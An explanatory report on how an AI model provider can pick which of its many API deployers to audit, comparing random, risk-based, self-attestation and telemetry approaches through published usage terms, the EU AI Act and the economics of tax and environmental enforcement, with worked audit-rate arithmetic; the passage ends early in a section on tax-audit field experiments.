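# Choosing which downstream deployers to audit when a model provider cannot check them all

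## The provider, its deployers and the four ways of checking them

A foundation model is a large AI model that its developer trains once and other firms put to many uses. The developer, or provider, usually sells access through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send text or images to the model and receive its answers. A deployer is a business that builds the model into its own product or service, such as a tutoring app or a tool that sorts job applications. Providers set rules for how deployers may use the model, but a large provider may have many thousands of deployers and can examine only a few closely. It has to decide which ones to examine and what to do about the rest. Researchers have measured almost nothing about how well any approach works on AI deployers, so most of the evidence comes from tax offices, financial supervisors and app stores, which have been short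 of inspectors for much longer.

The changelog at the end of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) records several approaches that the company has tried in turn. In 2021 the document was called "Use case guidelines". OpenAI added detailed case-by-case requirements in March of that year, and it kept lists of uses it would almost always approve and uses it disallowed, such as tweet and Instagram post generators. By March 2022 it had reorganised the rules around App Review, a procedure in which developers waited for approval.

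On 25 October 2022 OpenAI began letting developers launch an application as soon as they had registered it, provided that it complied with the policies and sent an identifier for each end user. To register, developers submitted a form with a description of about two sentences and a screen recording of under two minutes. Developers, rather than OpenAI, now first judged whether their applications complied. Fifteen days later OpenAI dropped the registration requirement too and announced that it would instead monitor for violations with a mix of automated and manual methods. It gave no reason in the changelog, though an obvious possibility is the labour of reviewing every new product by hand.

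OpenAI brought back prior approval four years later for a narrow group. Since 20 November 2026, firms that run an intermediary, meaning a service such as a model router or gateway that passes direct model access on to others, have needed OpenAI's review and approval. Ordinary deployers, which build a model into an application's features, do not need this approval. National security, intelligence and law enforcement uses also require approval, but OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes that as an existing requirement now written into the policies.

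### From provider to end user

Intermediaries are probably singled out because they limit what the provider and the end user can see of each other. Typically, an end user types something into the deployer's product, and the deployer's software adds its own instructions and sends everything to the provider under the deployer's account. The model's answer returns to the deployer's software, which determines what happens to it next. The provider's contract is with the deployer, and the provider often has no direct dealings with the end user. OpenAI's Services Agreement (May 2025 version) addresses this by making the customer responsible for everything that happens under its account, including what end users do through the customer's application.

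When deployers reach the model through an intermediary, many of them may share one account, and the provider may not easily be able to tell whose product the traffic comes from. A single decision about the intermediary therefore applies to all of those deployers.

A provider may be unable to see a deployer's traffic when the deployer uses a cloud platform. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has no access to what customers send or receive through its models on Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, according to its *Service Specific Terms*. Under its terms for customers on Google's cloud (Anthropic, 2024), it instead received usage data such as the volume of requests. However, Anthropic can now designate some models as "Covered Models" and may keep their inputs and outputs and review them for safety, even where the customer uses a cloud platform or has a promise of zero data retention.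 What a provider can see of a deployer therefore depends on the model and the sales channel as well as on the deployer.

### What the contract lets a provider do

Published terms give providers ample power to monitor traffic and cut customers off, but much less power to inspect a deployer's business.

OpenAI's agreement of May 2025 allows it to use customer content to enforce its policies and prevent abuse, and to limit or suspend the service if the customer breaks them. It may also ask the customer to suspend a particular end user's account, and do so itself if the customer is slow. The sections on customer obligations, content and suspension contain no right to inspect the customer's records or question its staff. (The agreement has since moved on: ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes in company terms, lists a version with effect from 1 January 2026.)

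Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* go further, requiring the customer to cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify its identity and how it uses the service. This too falls short of a right to audit, since the customer writes its own answers. But the requests have some force, because a customer who refuses is in breach, and Anthropic may suspend access when it reasonably believes that a customer is violating its policies. These terms date from 17 June 2025, and ConductAtlas had recorded no change to them by 21 October 2026.

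Google instead reserves the right to try the product. Its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) incorporate its general terms for APIs. Under a 2021 copy of those general terms (Google, 2021), Google may monitor use to verify compliance, which may include "accessing and using" the customer's application, and the customer agrees not to interfere. Much like a mystery shopper, Google can check anything that an ordinary user of the product could see, but the right does not obviously extend to the customer's internal operations. OpenAI may likewise review or test apps that run inside ChatGPT at any time, although its *Service terms* (2026) add that it has no obligation to review them. These apps connect to ChatGPT and are distinct from the products that customers build on OpenAI's API.

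When these documents let one party audit the other, the customer often holds that right. OpenAI's *Data processing addendum* lets a customer audit or inspect OpenAI's data protection, at the customer's expense and to the extent that data protection law requires.

These are standard terms, and large customers negotiate their own. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, a 2024 survey of 30 developers' rules, the Stanford researcher Klyman noted that outsiders cannot tell how far private agreements alter the published restrictions. Some of those agreements may well contain audit clauses. Under the standard terms, a provider can see a deployer's internal records only if the deployer consents, though the provider can threaten suspension.

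### What the law asks

The European Union has the most developed law on this division of labour, and it does not require model providers to audit their customers. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, providers of general-purpose models have had duties since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to fine them since 2 August 2026. Providers must document the model and give firms that build on it the information they need, including the acceptable use policy. Klyman pointed out when the Act was new that it requires providers to disclose this policy but not to enforce it. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, which gives them a reason to monitor customers but leaves them to choose which ones. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, gives providers a way to show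 that they meet these duties, and its standard documentation form has an entry for the use policy. China's rules go further. Klyman reports that its interim measures of 2023 require providers of generative AI services to act against illegal use with warnings, limits on functions and suspension.

Other duties in the AI Act fall on the businesses further down the chain. A firm that uses a high-risk system, for example one that screens job applicants, must have competent people oversee it, monitor how it works, keep its logs for at least six months and inform the people about whom it helps to make decisions. The Act of 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start of these duties, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit. Public authorities enforce them. (The Act's vocabulary can confuse here. It calls the firm that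 uses a system the deployer, while a firm that builds a product on someone else's model is a provider in its own right. A deployer in the broader sense used here may be either, or both.)

### Violations that show in the traffic, and violations that do not

Sometimes the request itself is the violation. If a deployer's users ask for malware or for sexual material involving children, software can look for evidence in the text or image that reaches the provider's servers. Even then, some context is missing. For example, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* permits security testing if the system's owner has authorised it, but a request for an exploit may read the same with or without that authorisation.

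Other rules concern what the deployer does before or after the model answers. Anthropic requires that a qualified person meaningfully review a "high-risk AI recommendation" before anyone delivers it as advice or acts on it. The category covers credit, hiring, insurance, medical treatment and several other areas. OpenAI bans automating high-stakes actions without human review in a similar list of areas. Suppose two companies each send a thousand CVs to the model and receive a thousand rankings. Their traffic can be identical even if a recruiter reads each ranking and overrules some of them at one company, while a script sends out the rejections at the other. Anthropic's exceptions make compliance even harder to judge from outside. An insurer may pay a claim on the model's recommendation without human review but may not refuse one that way, so the provider would also have to know how each case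 ended.

This hidden class of violations has grown. In an earlier *Usage policy update* from Anthropic, the high-risk requirements applied only where the model's outputs faced consumers, not to dealings between businesses. The current policy, which ConductAtlas dates to 12 November 2026, extends them to anyone who uses the model for such a recommendation. It also requires that limits on the speed or force of equipment the model controls not depend on the model's output, and that a qualified individual be able to stop the equipment, though a provider cannot tell from API calls where the emergency stop button is.

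Google forbids its API customers to build products directed at people under 18 or likely to be used by them. Anthropic allows products for minors under additional guidelines. A child's messages may sometimes reveal the child's age, but any age check is on the deployer's sign-up page, which the provider can visit but can't see through the model.

Providers can detect only some false claims to users from the requests they receive. Anthropic requires consumer-facing chatbots to disclose that they are AI, and OpenAI forbids deployers from stating or implying that the AI holds professional credentials. If a deployer instructs the model to introduce itself as a licensed therapist, the provider can find that instruction in each request. If the same claim appears in an advertisement or a banner above the chat window, the provider has to look at the product.

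Automated scanning already covers violations that show up in traffic across most deployers, so an audit adds most where a rule governs what the deployer does outside that traffic. The provider also has the least information about these violations when it chooses whom to audit.

### Four methods

An audit here is a close examination of one deployer that goes beyond what the provider sees routinely. It might mean using the product under a test account, asking for records of human review, or interviewing the staff who are supposed to do that review. Audits vary a lot in depth. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for outside audits of AI developers. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, which the paper considers not yet feasible, they can rule out significant deception. The proposal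 does not cover deployers, but the scale applies to them well enough, since a questionnaire and an inspection are both audits and only the inspection would expose a deployer that lies. The paper also calls for auditors to be free from commercial influence, a standard that a provider auditing its own paying customers does not meet.

In a random audit programme, the provider selects deployers by chance, with a known probability. Each audit takes skilled staff and the deployer's time, and if most deployers comply, most of that effort goes into auditing firms that have done nothing wrong. But the provider learns how common violations are among all its deployers, including kinds nobody had thought to look for. Looking harmless also doesn't protect a deployer from selection.

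Risk-based selection means choosing whom to audit by a score or judgement of how likely or how harmful a violation is. The score might use the deployer's industry, its volume of requests, past warnings and user complaints. Facebook took a similar approach when it investigated apps on its platform after the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018. The audits cost as much as random ones, and building the score costs extra, but a good score lets the provider find more violators with the same number of audits. However, a provider that audits only high scorers gets no evidence about low scorers, so its audits will not reveal whether the score misses some type of violator.

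Self-attestation, in which the deployer signs a statement that it complies, is much cheaper. Under OpenAI's terms for apps in ChatGPT, the developer represents and warrants that the app obeys the law and OpenAI's policies. The registration form of late 2022 worked in much the same way. Self-attestation costs the provider almost nothing per deployer, so it can ask all of them, and it can ask about things that traffic does not show, such as who reviews the rankings. But it receives only the deployer's own account. Honest deployers who had not read the rules may learn about them and change what they do. Klyman expects use restrictions to dissuade people even where enforcement has gaps, because most companies are not bad actors. That is a plausible judgement, but it is not based on measurement. A deployer that knows it is in violation can still sign, and the statement is then useful mainly as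 grounds for termination if an audit later proves it false.

Telemetry is the data on a deployer's use of the model that the provider's systems collect and scan automatically. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists the tools: classifiers (models that sort content into categories such as permitted and suspect), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares files with the digital fingerprints of known illegal material. People review some of what these tools flag. Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring*, which covers the OpenAI models that Microsoft sells through its Azure cloud, describes a similar process, in which authorised employees may step in when automated review is unavailable or its confidence is too low. Once a provider has built such a system, each further request costs little to scan, so telemetry can cover every deployer whose traffic the provider is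 able and allowed to read. It also reduces customers' privacy, which is why they bargain for zero retention. Some providers publish counts of bans and appeals, but it is still hard for outsiders to judge how accurate the scanning is. Klyman reports that in 2023 only 3 of 10 leading developers disclosed how they enforced their use policies.

A provider will usually combine these methods. Telemetry flags and attested answers can feed a risk score, and an attestation gives an auditor specific claims to check. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar mixture for developers, with periodic deep assessments, reviews after major changes or incidents, and continuous automated monitoring, because an audit's conclusions can go out of date within days or weeks. An audit of a deployer can go out of date just as fast, because the deployer can rewrite its product in that time.

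### Counting what an audit programme achieves

A few rates make it possible to compare these methods, and it is easy to mix them up. Suppose a provider has 10,000 deployers, of whom 500 are in violation of some rule, and suppose it can carry out 100 audits a year. The audit rate is the share of all deployers audited in a period, here 1%. The base rate is the share of all deployers that are in violation, here 5%. The hit rate is the share of audits that find a violation, and the detection rate is the share of all violators that the provider finds. If an audit never overlooks a violation, the rates obey a simple identity:

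detection rate = audit rate × hit rate ÷ base rate

The hit rate depends on how the provider chooses which deployers to audit. Since 5% of deployers are violators, random audits will find a violator 5% of the time on average. In the table below, the 30% hit rate for a useful risk score is an invented figure, and the last row shows the ideal case, in which the provider audits only violators.

| How the provider selects | Audits | Violators found | Hit rate | Detection rate |
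|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 100 | 5 | 5% | 1% |
| By a useful risk score | 100 | 30 | 30% | 6% |
| With perfect foresight | 100 | 100 | 100% | 20% |

A 30% hit rate is a success compared with random selection, but it leaves 470 of the 500 violators undetected. Even perfect foresight would leave 400, since 100 audits cannot find more than 100 firms. The random programme performs poorly in the table, but it is the only one of the three whose hit rate estimates the base rate. The estimate is rough, since 5 hits in 100 random audits are compatible with a base rate anywhere between about 2% and 11%. It will also be too low if auditors miss violations. If audits catch only 60% of the violators they examine, the expected hit rate falls to 3%, and a provider that treated this as the base rate would believe it had 300 violators instead of 500.

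With detection rates this low, much of the value of auditing has to come from its effect on behaviour. Specific deterrence is the change in behaviour of firms that have been audited. In the risk-score example, it can bring at most 30 violators into compliance, and fewer if some relapse. General deterrence is the change in behaviour of firms that have not been audited but know they could be. If news of the programme led one in ten of the 470 remaining violators to comply, that would be 47 firms, more than the audits found directly. The one in ten, like the 30%, is an invented figure, and the case for auditing more deployers or publicising the audits widely depends heavily on the real rate.

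## What enforcement theory says about whom to audit

Since the late 1960s, economists have modelled how people respond to the threat of inspection, mostly with criminals and taxpayers in mind. These models show what general deterrence should depend on, and they rule out some audit plans that sound sensible, but measuring its actual size takes field experiments.

### When a violation stops paying

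The starting point is an essay by the Chicago economist Gary Becker, *Crime and Punishment* (1968, reprinted in 1974). Becker dispensed with special theories of the criminal mind and assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. A deployer can make the same calculation. Let g be what a violation is worth to it in a year, for example the salary of a reviewer it does not hire. Let p be the probability that the provider audits it that year, d the chance that an audit finds the violation, and F everything the deployer loses if that happens. The deployer gains g for certain and loses F with probability p × d, so violating brings it g − p × d × F on average. The threat of an audit therefore deters the violation when

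p × d × F ≥ g

Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied this reasoning to income tax in 1972, and Sandmo later restated the result in *An Evasive Topic*. A taxpayer pays tax at rate t on the income he reports and, if the tax office catches him, a higher rate θ on the income he hid. He will hide at least some income whenever t > pθ. Here t corresponds to g and θ to F, and the model assumes that an audit always finds hidden income. His dislike of risk affects how much he hides but not whether he hides anything, because the first dollar hidden adds almost no risk. When a violation is all-or-nothing, attitudes to risk can also affect whether it happens. Becker showed that people who dislike risk respond more to a larger penalty than to an equal percentage increase in the probability of punishment, and that people who like risk do the reverse. A start-up with three months of cash left may well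 behave like a risk lover, since it has little to lose.

Suppose a provider has 10,000 deployers, 300 of which violate a rule in ways that do not show in their traffic. The provider can carry out 200 audits a year, and an audit finds a violation 80% of the time. Each violation is worth $10,000 a year to the deployer, and termination would cost the deployer $200,000. To deter violations, the annual audit probability has to reach 10,000 ÷ (0.8 × 200,000), or 6.25%. If the provider spreads its 200 audits evenly, each deployer faces a 2% chance of an audit. A violator's expected penalty is then $3,200, less than a third of the gain, so none of the 300 has a reason to stop. Raising every deployer's audit probability to 6.25% would take 625 audits a year.

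The condition predicts far more cheating than seems to occur. Sandmo shows that if the penalty rate is twice the tax rate, everyone should evade unless the chance of detection exceeds one half, yet realistic audit rates are well below 10% and most people seem to pay. He offers several explanations. Employers report wages directly to the tax office, so hiding them is pointless. People may overestimate the chance of an audit, and their decisions depend on the chance they perceive. Some would feel ashamed if caught, or guilty even if not.

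Most of this carries over to deployers. Telemetry reveals violations in the traffic roughly as employers' reports reveal wages, so the condition matters most for conduct that telemetry does not cover. Conscience and habit presumably explain why many of the 9,700 compliant deployers comply, and the example assumes that they would keep complying without audits. But the gap between perceived and actual probability could help or hurt the provider. A deployer that has never heard of anyone being audited may think p is zero.

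Sandmo also points out that the model equates discovery with conviction, although a taxpayer may win in court. A large customer may likewise persuade a provider to overlook what its auditors found. For deterrence, d has to be the chance that an audit ends in a penalty.

### Why a provider cannot simply raise the penalty

Audits cost money, but threatening a penalty costs little until it has to be imposed. In Becker's model, if offenders are neutral about risk, the cheapest policy is therefore to push p towards zero and raise F to compensate. *The Tax Compliance Game* (Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde, 1986) reports a joking description of this advice as "hanging with probability zero". The paper caps the fine at the taxpayer's income and treats it as fixed, because legislatures, rather than tax offices, set fines.

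A provider faces a tighter cap. Its published terms rely on suspension and termination rather than fines, so F is mostly the value of lost access. Becker priced a prison sentence by adding the earnings the prisoner forgoes to the value he places on his freedom, which suggests a way to estimate F. A terminated deployer loses the product's profit until it runs on another model, and also pays for the move. If the product earns $50,000 a month and the move takes four months, F is about $200,000, as in the example.

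The availability of rival models therefore weakens the provider's threat. Suppose the deployer already reaches several models through an intermediary and can resume service in two weeks. F falls to $25,000, and the audit probability needed to deter it rises from 6.25% to 50%, which would take 5,000 audits a year. If F falls below $12,500, even auditing every deployer every year would not deter it, because the audits miss a fifth of violations. The provider also loses revenue when it terminates a customer, so a deployer that pays a lot may doubt that the provider would carry out the threat.

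That leaves p, the chance of an audit, and d, the chance that an audit finds a violation. The condition depends only on their product, so 200 audits that find 80% of violations deter as well as 400 that find 40%. The economist Rablen studied this choice between more audits and more effective ones, and found that a tax office that maximises revenue audits more often than would be best for compliance. A provider could make the same mistake if it reported only how many audits it completed and not how thorough they were. A questionnaire has a d close to zero if the deployer is willing to lie.

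### Spreading audits out or concentrating them

With a 2% chance of an audit, the invented provider deters nobody, but it could deter some deployers without doing more audits. Lazear (2004) makes the argument with traffic police in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*. If a few officers patrol a long road at secret locations, the chance of a ticket on any given mile is small and drivers speed everywhere. If the police announce where they are, drivers slow down at least there. Announcing is better when the expected fine under secret patrols is too small to deter speeding but the fine for certain detection is large enough. The invented provider is in that position because its 2% audit rate creates an expected penalty of $3,200, which is below the $10,000 needed to deter a deployer, while a certain audit would raise the expected penalty to $160,000.

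In the simplest version, the police are certain to catch anyone who speeds on a patrolled mile. In the more general version, they can patrol a longer stretch part of the time, as the California Highway Patrol did on the July 4 weekend of 2004, when it announced that it would look for drunk drivers along 250 miles of Interstate 80. A 6.25% risk of an audit is enough to make violating unprofitable, so the provider can deter a group of up to 3,200 deployers (200 / 6.25%) if it names the group and announces that all 200 audits will fall on it. If violators are spread evenly, 96 of the 300 are in a group of that size and stop. If the group is instead a category that contains 200 of the 300, such as hiring and credit tools, 200 stop.

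If deployers behaved as the model assumes, these audits would find no violations. Lazear notes a related conflict in tax enforcement, where secret audit rules can bring in more money because people cheat and then pay fines, even when announced rules would prevent more fraud. A provider collects no fines, but it may judge its audit team by the number of violators found. By that measure, the evenly spread programme, which catches about five violators and deters none, looks better than an announced programme that deters 96.

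The case for concentrating audits weakens when deployers differ in how much they gain from a violation. Suppose another 300 deployers would gain only $2,000 from the same violation. Auditing all deployers at the same 2% rate deters these 300, because the expected penalty of $3,200 exceeds their gain. If the provider instead moves every audit into a randomly chosen group of 3,200, about 204 of them fall outside it and start to violate, while only 96 of the deployers with more to gain stop. Total violations rise from 300 to 408. Lazear's fuller model allows for such differences, and the best plan then depends on how the gains are distributed. A provider is unlikely to know that distribution, but it could estimate it roughly from compliance costs, such as the salary of a hiring reviewer, which is not hard to look up.

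A provider that concentrates its audits need not always audit the same firms. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005), in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*, show that short periods of intense surveillance of arbitrary groups can be part of the best policy for police who want to minimise crime. The police have to tell the group in advance, but its members need not be any more criminal than other people. A provider could pick a new group of 3,200 deployers at random each year and cover nearly all deployers in three years. How much this achieves depends on how easily deployers can start complying for their year and stop afterwards. A deployer that has built an age check into its sign-up page will probably leave it there, but one that has hired temporary reviewers can let them go.

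### Why audits should be hard to predict

Once an announced audit programme has made deployers comply, each further audit on its own wastes money, and the provider will be tempted to skip it. Deployers may expect this and ignore the announcement. Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde call such announcements "empty threats" and exclude them from their model. The tax office in that model audits only when an audit is worth its cost, given the returns it has received. Game theorists call this kind of model an inspection game.

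For example, suppose 1,000 of the provider's deployers sell hiring tools, and 100 of these would skip human review if they could get away with it. An audit costs the provider $4,000, and avoiding the harm and embarrassment of a violation is worth $100,000 to it. Since audits find 80% of violations, an audit pays for itself only if more than 5% of the hiring tools are in violation.

If the provider never audits, all 100 violate. That is 10% of the tools, enough to make auditing worthwhile, so the provider should start. If it audits all 1,000, nobody violates and the audits are wasted, so it should stop. Any predictable plan gives one side a reason to change its plan. The two sides settle only when the provider audits each tool with 6.25% probability, which makes violating and complying equally attractive to the deployers, and 50 of the 100 violate, which makes auditing and not auditing equally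 attractive to the provider. This is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own.

In this equilibrium, 50 hiring tools would violate even if 200 were willing to instead of 100. Louis Wilde explains the tax version of this result in *The Tax Compliance* (1986), an article in Caltech's magazine: when more people are willing to cheat, the tax office wants to audit more, which deters cheating, and in the simple model the two effects cancel exactly. Raising the penalty F does not reduce violations here either. Doubling it halves the audit rate and leaves 50 violators. A larger fine does reduce cheating in the tax model, because the tax office keeps the fine and so has more reason to audit.

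The case where violators are rare matters more for providers. Only 3% of the 10,000 deployers are in violation, below the 5% at which an audit pays for itself. A provider that weighed each audit separately would never audit anyone at random, and all 300 violators would continue. Graetz and colleagues find the same outcome when few taxpayers are willing to cheat or when audits are expensive. To keep auditing at random, the provider has to commit to it, for instance by publishing the number of audits it will carry out or by paying an outside firm in advance to do them.

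A fixed audit budget weakens deterrence as more people cheat. In a companion paper, *A Model of Tax Compliance with Budget-Constrained Auditors*, Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde (1984) limit the share of people the tax office can audit. Each additional cheat then makes the office less likely to reach any of the others, which they call a congestion effect. They conclude that a binding budget generally leads everyone who can gain from cheating to cheat. They give some evidence that the limit was real in the United States. In 1979 the tax service found 9.4 million cases of underreporting by matching returns against other records, but it investigated only 3.6 million of them, although the investigations brought in ten times what they cost on average. For the invented provider, 200 audits are enough to deter a suspect group of up to 3,200 deployers, but if the group grows to 6,400, each deployer's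 chance of being audited drops to about 3% and none of them is deterred.

These models assume that everyone knows the audit probability and calculates correctly. Taxpayers have had decades to form an impression of the odds, but deployers will be new to the audit programme, and their behaviour in its first years could be far from any equilibrium. The models still support a modest practical lesson, which is that a provider should not let deployers work out exactly who is safe from an audit.

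### Auditing everyone below a line

A provider that can commit to an audit rule in advance can also choose whom to audit based on what deployers report about themselves. In *Income tax compliance in a principal-agent framework*, Reinganum and Wilde (1985) compared random audits with a cut-off rule, under which the tax office audits everyone who reports an income below a threshold and nobody who reports more. They found that cut-off rules always do at least as well as random audits and sometimes do better. If taxes and fines are fixed sums, cut-off rules are the cheapest way to make people report truthfully.

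A person with a high income who reports a low one is certain to be audited, so he reports at least the cut-off amount. Only people who really are poor report less. The commitment problem is severe here because, as the Caltech article observes, the audits then fall only on people who have no reason to lie, and the tax office has to keep auditing them to keep the rich honest.

The rule is hard to apply to self-attestation. A taxpayer who reports enough income to avoid an audit has to pay tax on that income, but a deployer pays nothing to state that a qualified person reviews every recommendation. If the provider audits only the deployers that admit to having no reviewer, every violator will claim to have one, and the provider will audit only the few deployers that honestly said they had none.

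A provider could fix this by making the safe answer more burdensome to give. It might let deployers choose between sending in a sample of their review records every month and joining a pool where each deployer has a 6.25% chance of being audited. With 200 audits, the pool can hold 3,200 deployers. Keeping genuine records costs about as much as complying, so a violator gains little by choosing to send them. It could still forge the records, and current language models make forgery easy, so the provider would also need to audit some of the deployers that send records.

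Kim Border and Joel Sobel worked out the most efficient audit system for an idealised tax office, according to the Caltech article. In their system, the probability of an audit falls steadily as reported income rises, and people whom an audit shows to be honest get a rebate. Border did not expect lawmakers to pay people for doing what they ought to do, but model providers set their own prices and could give a credit to any deployer that passes an audit. In the condition above, the credit adds to F because a deployer caught in violation loses it. Where F is only $25,000, a $5,000 credit lowers the audit probability needed from 50% to about 42%. This reduction is small, but it does not depend on how quickly the deployer can switch to another model.

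Border and Sobel also assumed that an audit reveals the truth unambiguously and that taxpayers are neutral about risk. The first assumption is especially doubtful for deployers. Two auditors could disagree about whether a recruiter who spends eight seconds on each ranking has "meaningfully" reviewed it.

### Watching past violators more closely

Risk-based selection often starts with the firms that have broken the rules before. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington gave this practice a theoretical basis while trying to explain why American firms mostly complied with pollution rules even though inspections were rare and fines small or absent. *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Friesen, 2001) sets out the scheme formally. The regulator divides firms into a main group, which it inspects rarely and punishes lightly, and a target group, which it inspects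 often and punishes heavily. A firm in the main group that fails an inspection moves to the target group, and it can return only after passing an inspection there.

A firm in the target group has two reasons to comply: it avoids the heavy penalty, and it may earn release from the group. It may therefore comply even when compliance costs more than the expected penalty. Suppose the invented provider punishes violators in the target group with a suspension that costs them $40,000, rather than terminating them. If the expected penalty alone had to match the cost of compliance, the audit probability would have to be 31.25%. Now suppose that a deployer that passes an audit returns to the main group, where the provider audits 2% of firms a year and answers a first violation with a warning. If the deployer values next year's money at 90% of this year's, Friesen's formulas give a required probability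 of about 17%, so the prospect of release cuts the required probability by almost half.

A drawback of the scheme is that release is valuable partly because a released deployer can violate again. With only a warning at stake in the main group, a firm that finds compliance moderately expensive breaks the rule there, complies in the target group, and moves back and forth. Friesen shows that two groups offer no advantage if the regulator wants full compliance, because the target group is no threat to a firm that always complies. So the scheme deters known violators with few audits but does little about violators the provider has not yet caught. At 2% coverage and with a d of 0.8, the provider would catch about five of its 300 violators in the first year and would need more than 40 years to catch half.

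Friesen also finds that a regulator can achieve the same compliance with fewer inspections by moving firms into the target group at random, rather than after a violation, and releasing them only after a clean inspection. The regulator then doesn't need to inspect the main group at all. This works only for moderate compliance goals and costs, and it assumes that all firms are alike. If 9,700 of 10,000 deployers comply anyway, the provider can use past violations to identify which deployers are worth watching, but random selection ignores that information.

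Cason and Gangadharan (2006) tested the scheme in the laboratory with participants who faced low, medium or high compliance costs, and found that compliance changed less sharply than the theory predicts. Heyes and Rickman (1999), in *Regulatory dealing*, offer another explanation for Harrington's puzzle, in which the regulator tolerates some violations in exchange for compliance elsewhere. A provider would be making that kind of deal if it overlooked a large customer's missing disclosure while pressing that customer on human review.

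Shimshack and Ward (2018) challenge the common practice of treating frequent violators more harshly. Applying their analysis to the US Clean Water Act, they found that an additional sanction deters ten times as many violations when regulators direct it at infrequent violators. Threatening these firms costs the regulator less because they rarely violate, so it seldom has to carry out the threat. The result is about penalties, not whom to inspect, but it matters to providers because they lose a paying customer with every termination. It suggests making a credible threat to the many deployers that mostly comply, as well as keeping a list of bad ones.

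Under Harrington's scheme, a deployer may also be able to create a new account and start again in the main group, so the scheme works only as well as the provider's identity checks. Environmental regulators rarely face this problem because a factory cannot easily reopen under another name.

### What 200 audits find

Deterring violations is one reason to audit a particular deployer, and finding violators is another. The earlier arithmetic on hit rates also applies to the invented provider, which has a base rate of 3% and a score that raises the hit rate tenfold, to 30%. The provider could also split its audits, choosing 160 deployers by score and 40 at random. The last column of the table assumes that audits miss a fifth of violations.

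| How the provider uses its 200 audits | Violators audited | Violators found when d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All at random | 6 | 5 |
| All by the score | 60 | 48 |
| 160 by the score, 40 at random | 49 | 39 |

The split programme reaches 11 fewer violators than the fully targeted one. The real loss is probably a little smaller, because the 40 audits the provider gives up are of the lowest-scoring deployers on its list, where the hit rate is likely below 30%.

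Targeting also helps deter violations. Under the fully targeted programme, the provider audits 60 of 300 violators, so the average violator faces a 20% chance of an audit, well above the 6.25% needed. But a violator with a high score may be almost certain to be audited, while one whose score never reaches the top 200 faces no risk. Deployers who learn what goes into the score can try to lower their own. The Caltech article reports that the US tax service kept its scoring formula secret. A provider can do the same and still follow Lazear's advice by announcing which category it will audit heavily, but not how it picks firms within that category.

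The 40 random audits deter hardly anyone, since they give each deployer a 0.4% chance of an audit and an expected penalty of $640. They are useful because they give the provider information about the rest of its deployers. Suppose the targeted hit rate drops from 30% to 15% over two years. The violators may have started to comply, or they may have learned to keep their scores low. The provider can't distinguish these cases from targeted audits alone, but it eventually can with random audits, because the base rate of violations falls only if violators have stopped.

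The provider has to keep the two sets of results separate. About 49 hits in 200 audits is a combined hit rate of nearly 25%, and anyone who took that for the base rate would conclude that there were almost 2,500 violators instead of 300. (Some algorithms adjust the mixture of targeted and exploratory audits as results come in, and researchers have tested them on past tax audits.)

### How many random audits are enough

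Forty random audits a year may be too few to reach even one violator. If 3% of deployers are violators, the chance that none of the 40 audits reaches one is 0.97⁴⁰, or about 30%. More generally, n random audits reach at least one violator with probability 1 − (1 − b)ⁿ, where b is the share of deployers who are violators. At 3%, the provider needs 99 audits for a 95% chance of reaching one. If audits miss a fifth of violations, only 2.4% of audits would find one, and the provider needs 124 for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

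Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) do the same calculation in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, which proposes that auditors inside AI companies examine whether staff understand the research that AI systems carry out for them. If 25% of projects would fail such an audit, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, but if only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. They recommend choosing some of the audits at random or by stratified sampling (drawing separately from each part of the organisation) so that the company can follow trends. When failure rates are low, they expect auditors to also need risk cues to spot problems early.

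Stratified sampling would suit a provider whose score systematically misses some violators. Suppose 100 of the 300 violators are among the 8,000 deployers with the lowest scores. If the provider draws all 40 of its random audits from those 8,000, it has about a 40% chance of auditing at least one of those 100 violators in the first year and nearly an 80% chance within three years. It loses nothing by leaving high scorers out of the random audits, since the targeted audits already cover many of them.

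A provider can use the same formula to interpret audits that find nothing. If n audits turn up no violations, the base rate is below roughly 3/n, with 95% confidence, but this limit holds only if the audits are random. The 3 arises because (1 − b)ⁿ falls to 5% when n × b is about 3. Zero findings in 40 audits are compatible with a base rate of up to about 7%, or 700 deployers. Zero findings in 200 audits lower the limit to 1.5%, or 150 deployers, though the limit is nearly 190 deployers if the audits miss a fifth of violations. A provider could pool 200 random audits over five years, but only if the base rate stayed much the same, which is a strong assumption when products change so quickly.

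Random audits are also a poor way to find very rare, very harmful violations. If 5 deployers in 10,000 were helping users plan violent attacks, 200 random audits would have only about a 10% chance of reaching any of them. To have a 95% chance, the provider would have to audit about 4,500 deployers. For such cases, it has to rely on telemetry, complaints and tips, and on a score that weighs harm as well as likelihood.

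## Field experiments on whether audits change behaviour

Tax offices can test deterrence directly by choosing at random whom to audit or threaten with an audit, then checking whether behaviour changes in the next round of tax returns. Several have done this since the 1990s, and most found that people report more after an audit or the threat of one. But the one study that separated mistakes from deliberate evasion found improvement only among people who had made mistakes, whereas the economic models assume that all violators act deliberately.

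### Letters that threaten an audit

In January 1995 the Minnesota Department of Revenue told 1,724 taxpayers by letter that it had picked them at random and would closely examine the returns they were about to file. It warned that it might also review earlier years if it found irregularities. *The Minnesota Income Tax Compliance Experiment* (Coleman, 1996) compared the change in these taxpayers' reported income and tax since the previous year with the change among similar taxpayers who got no letter. The sample included many people with business or farm income because no employer reports that income to the tax office.

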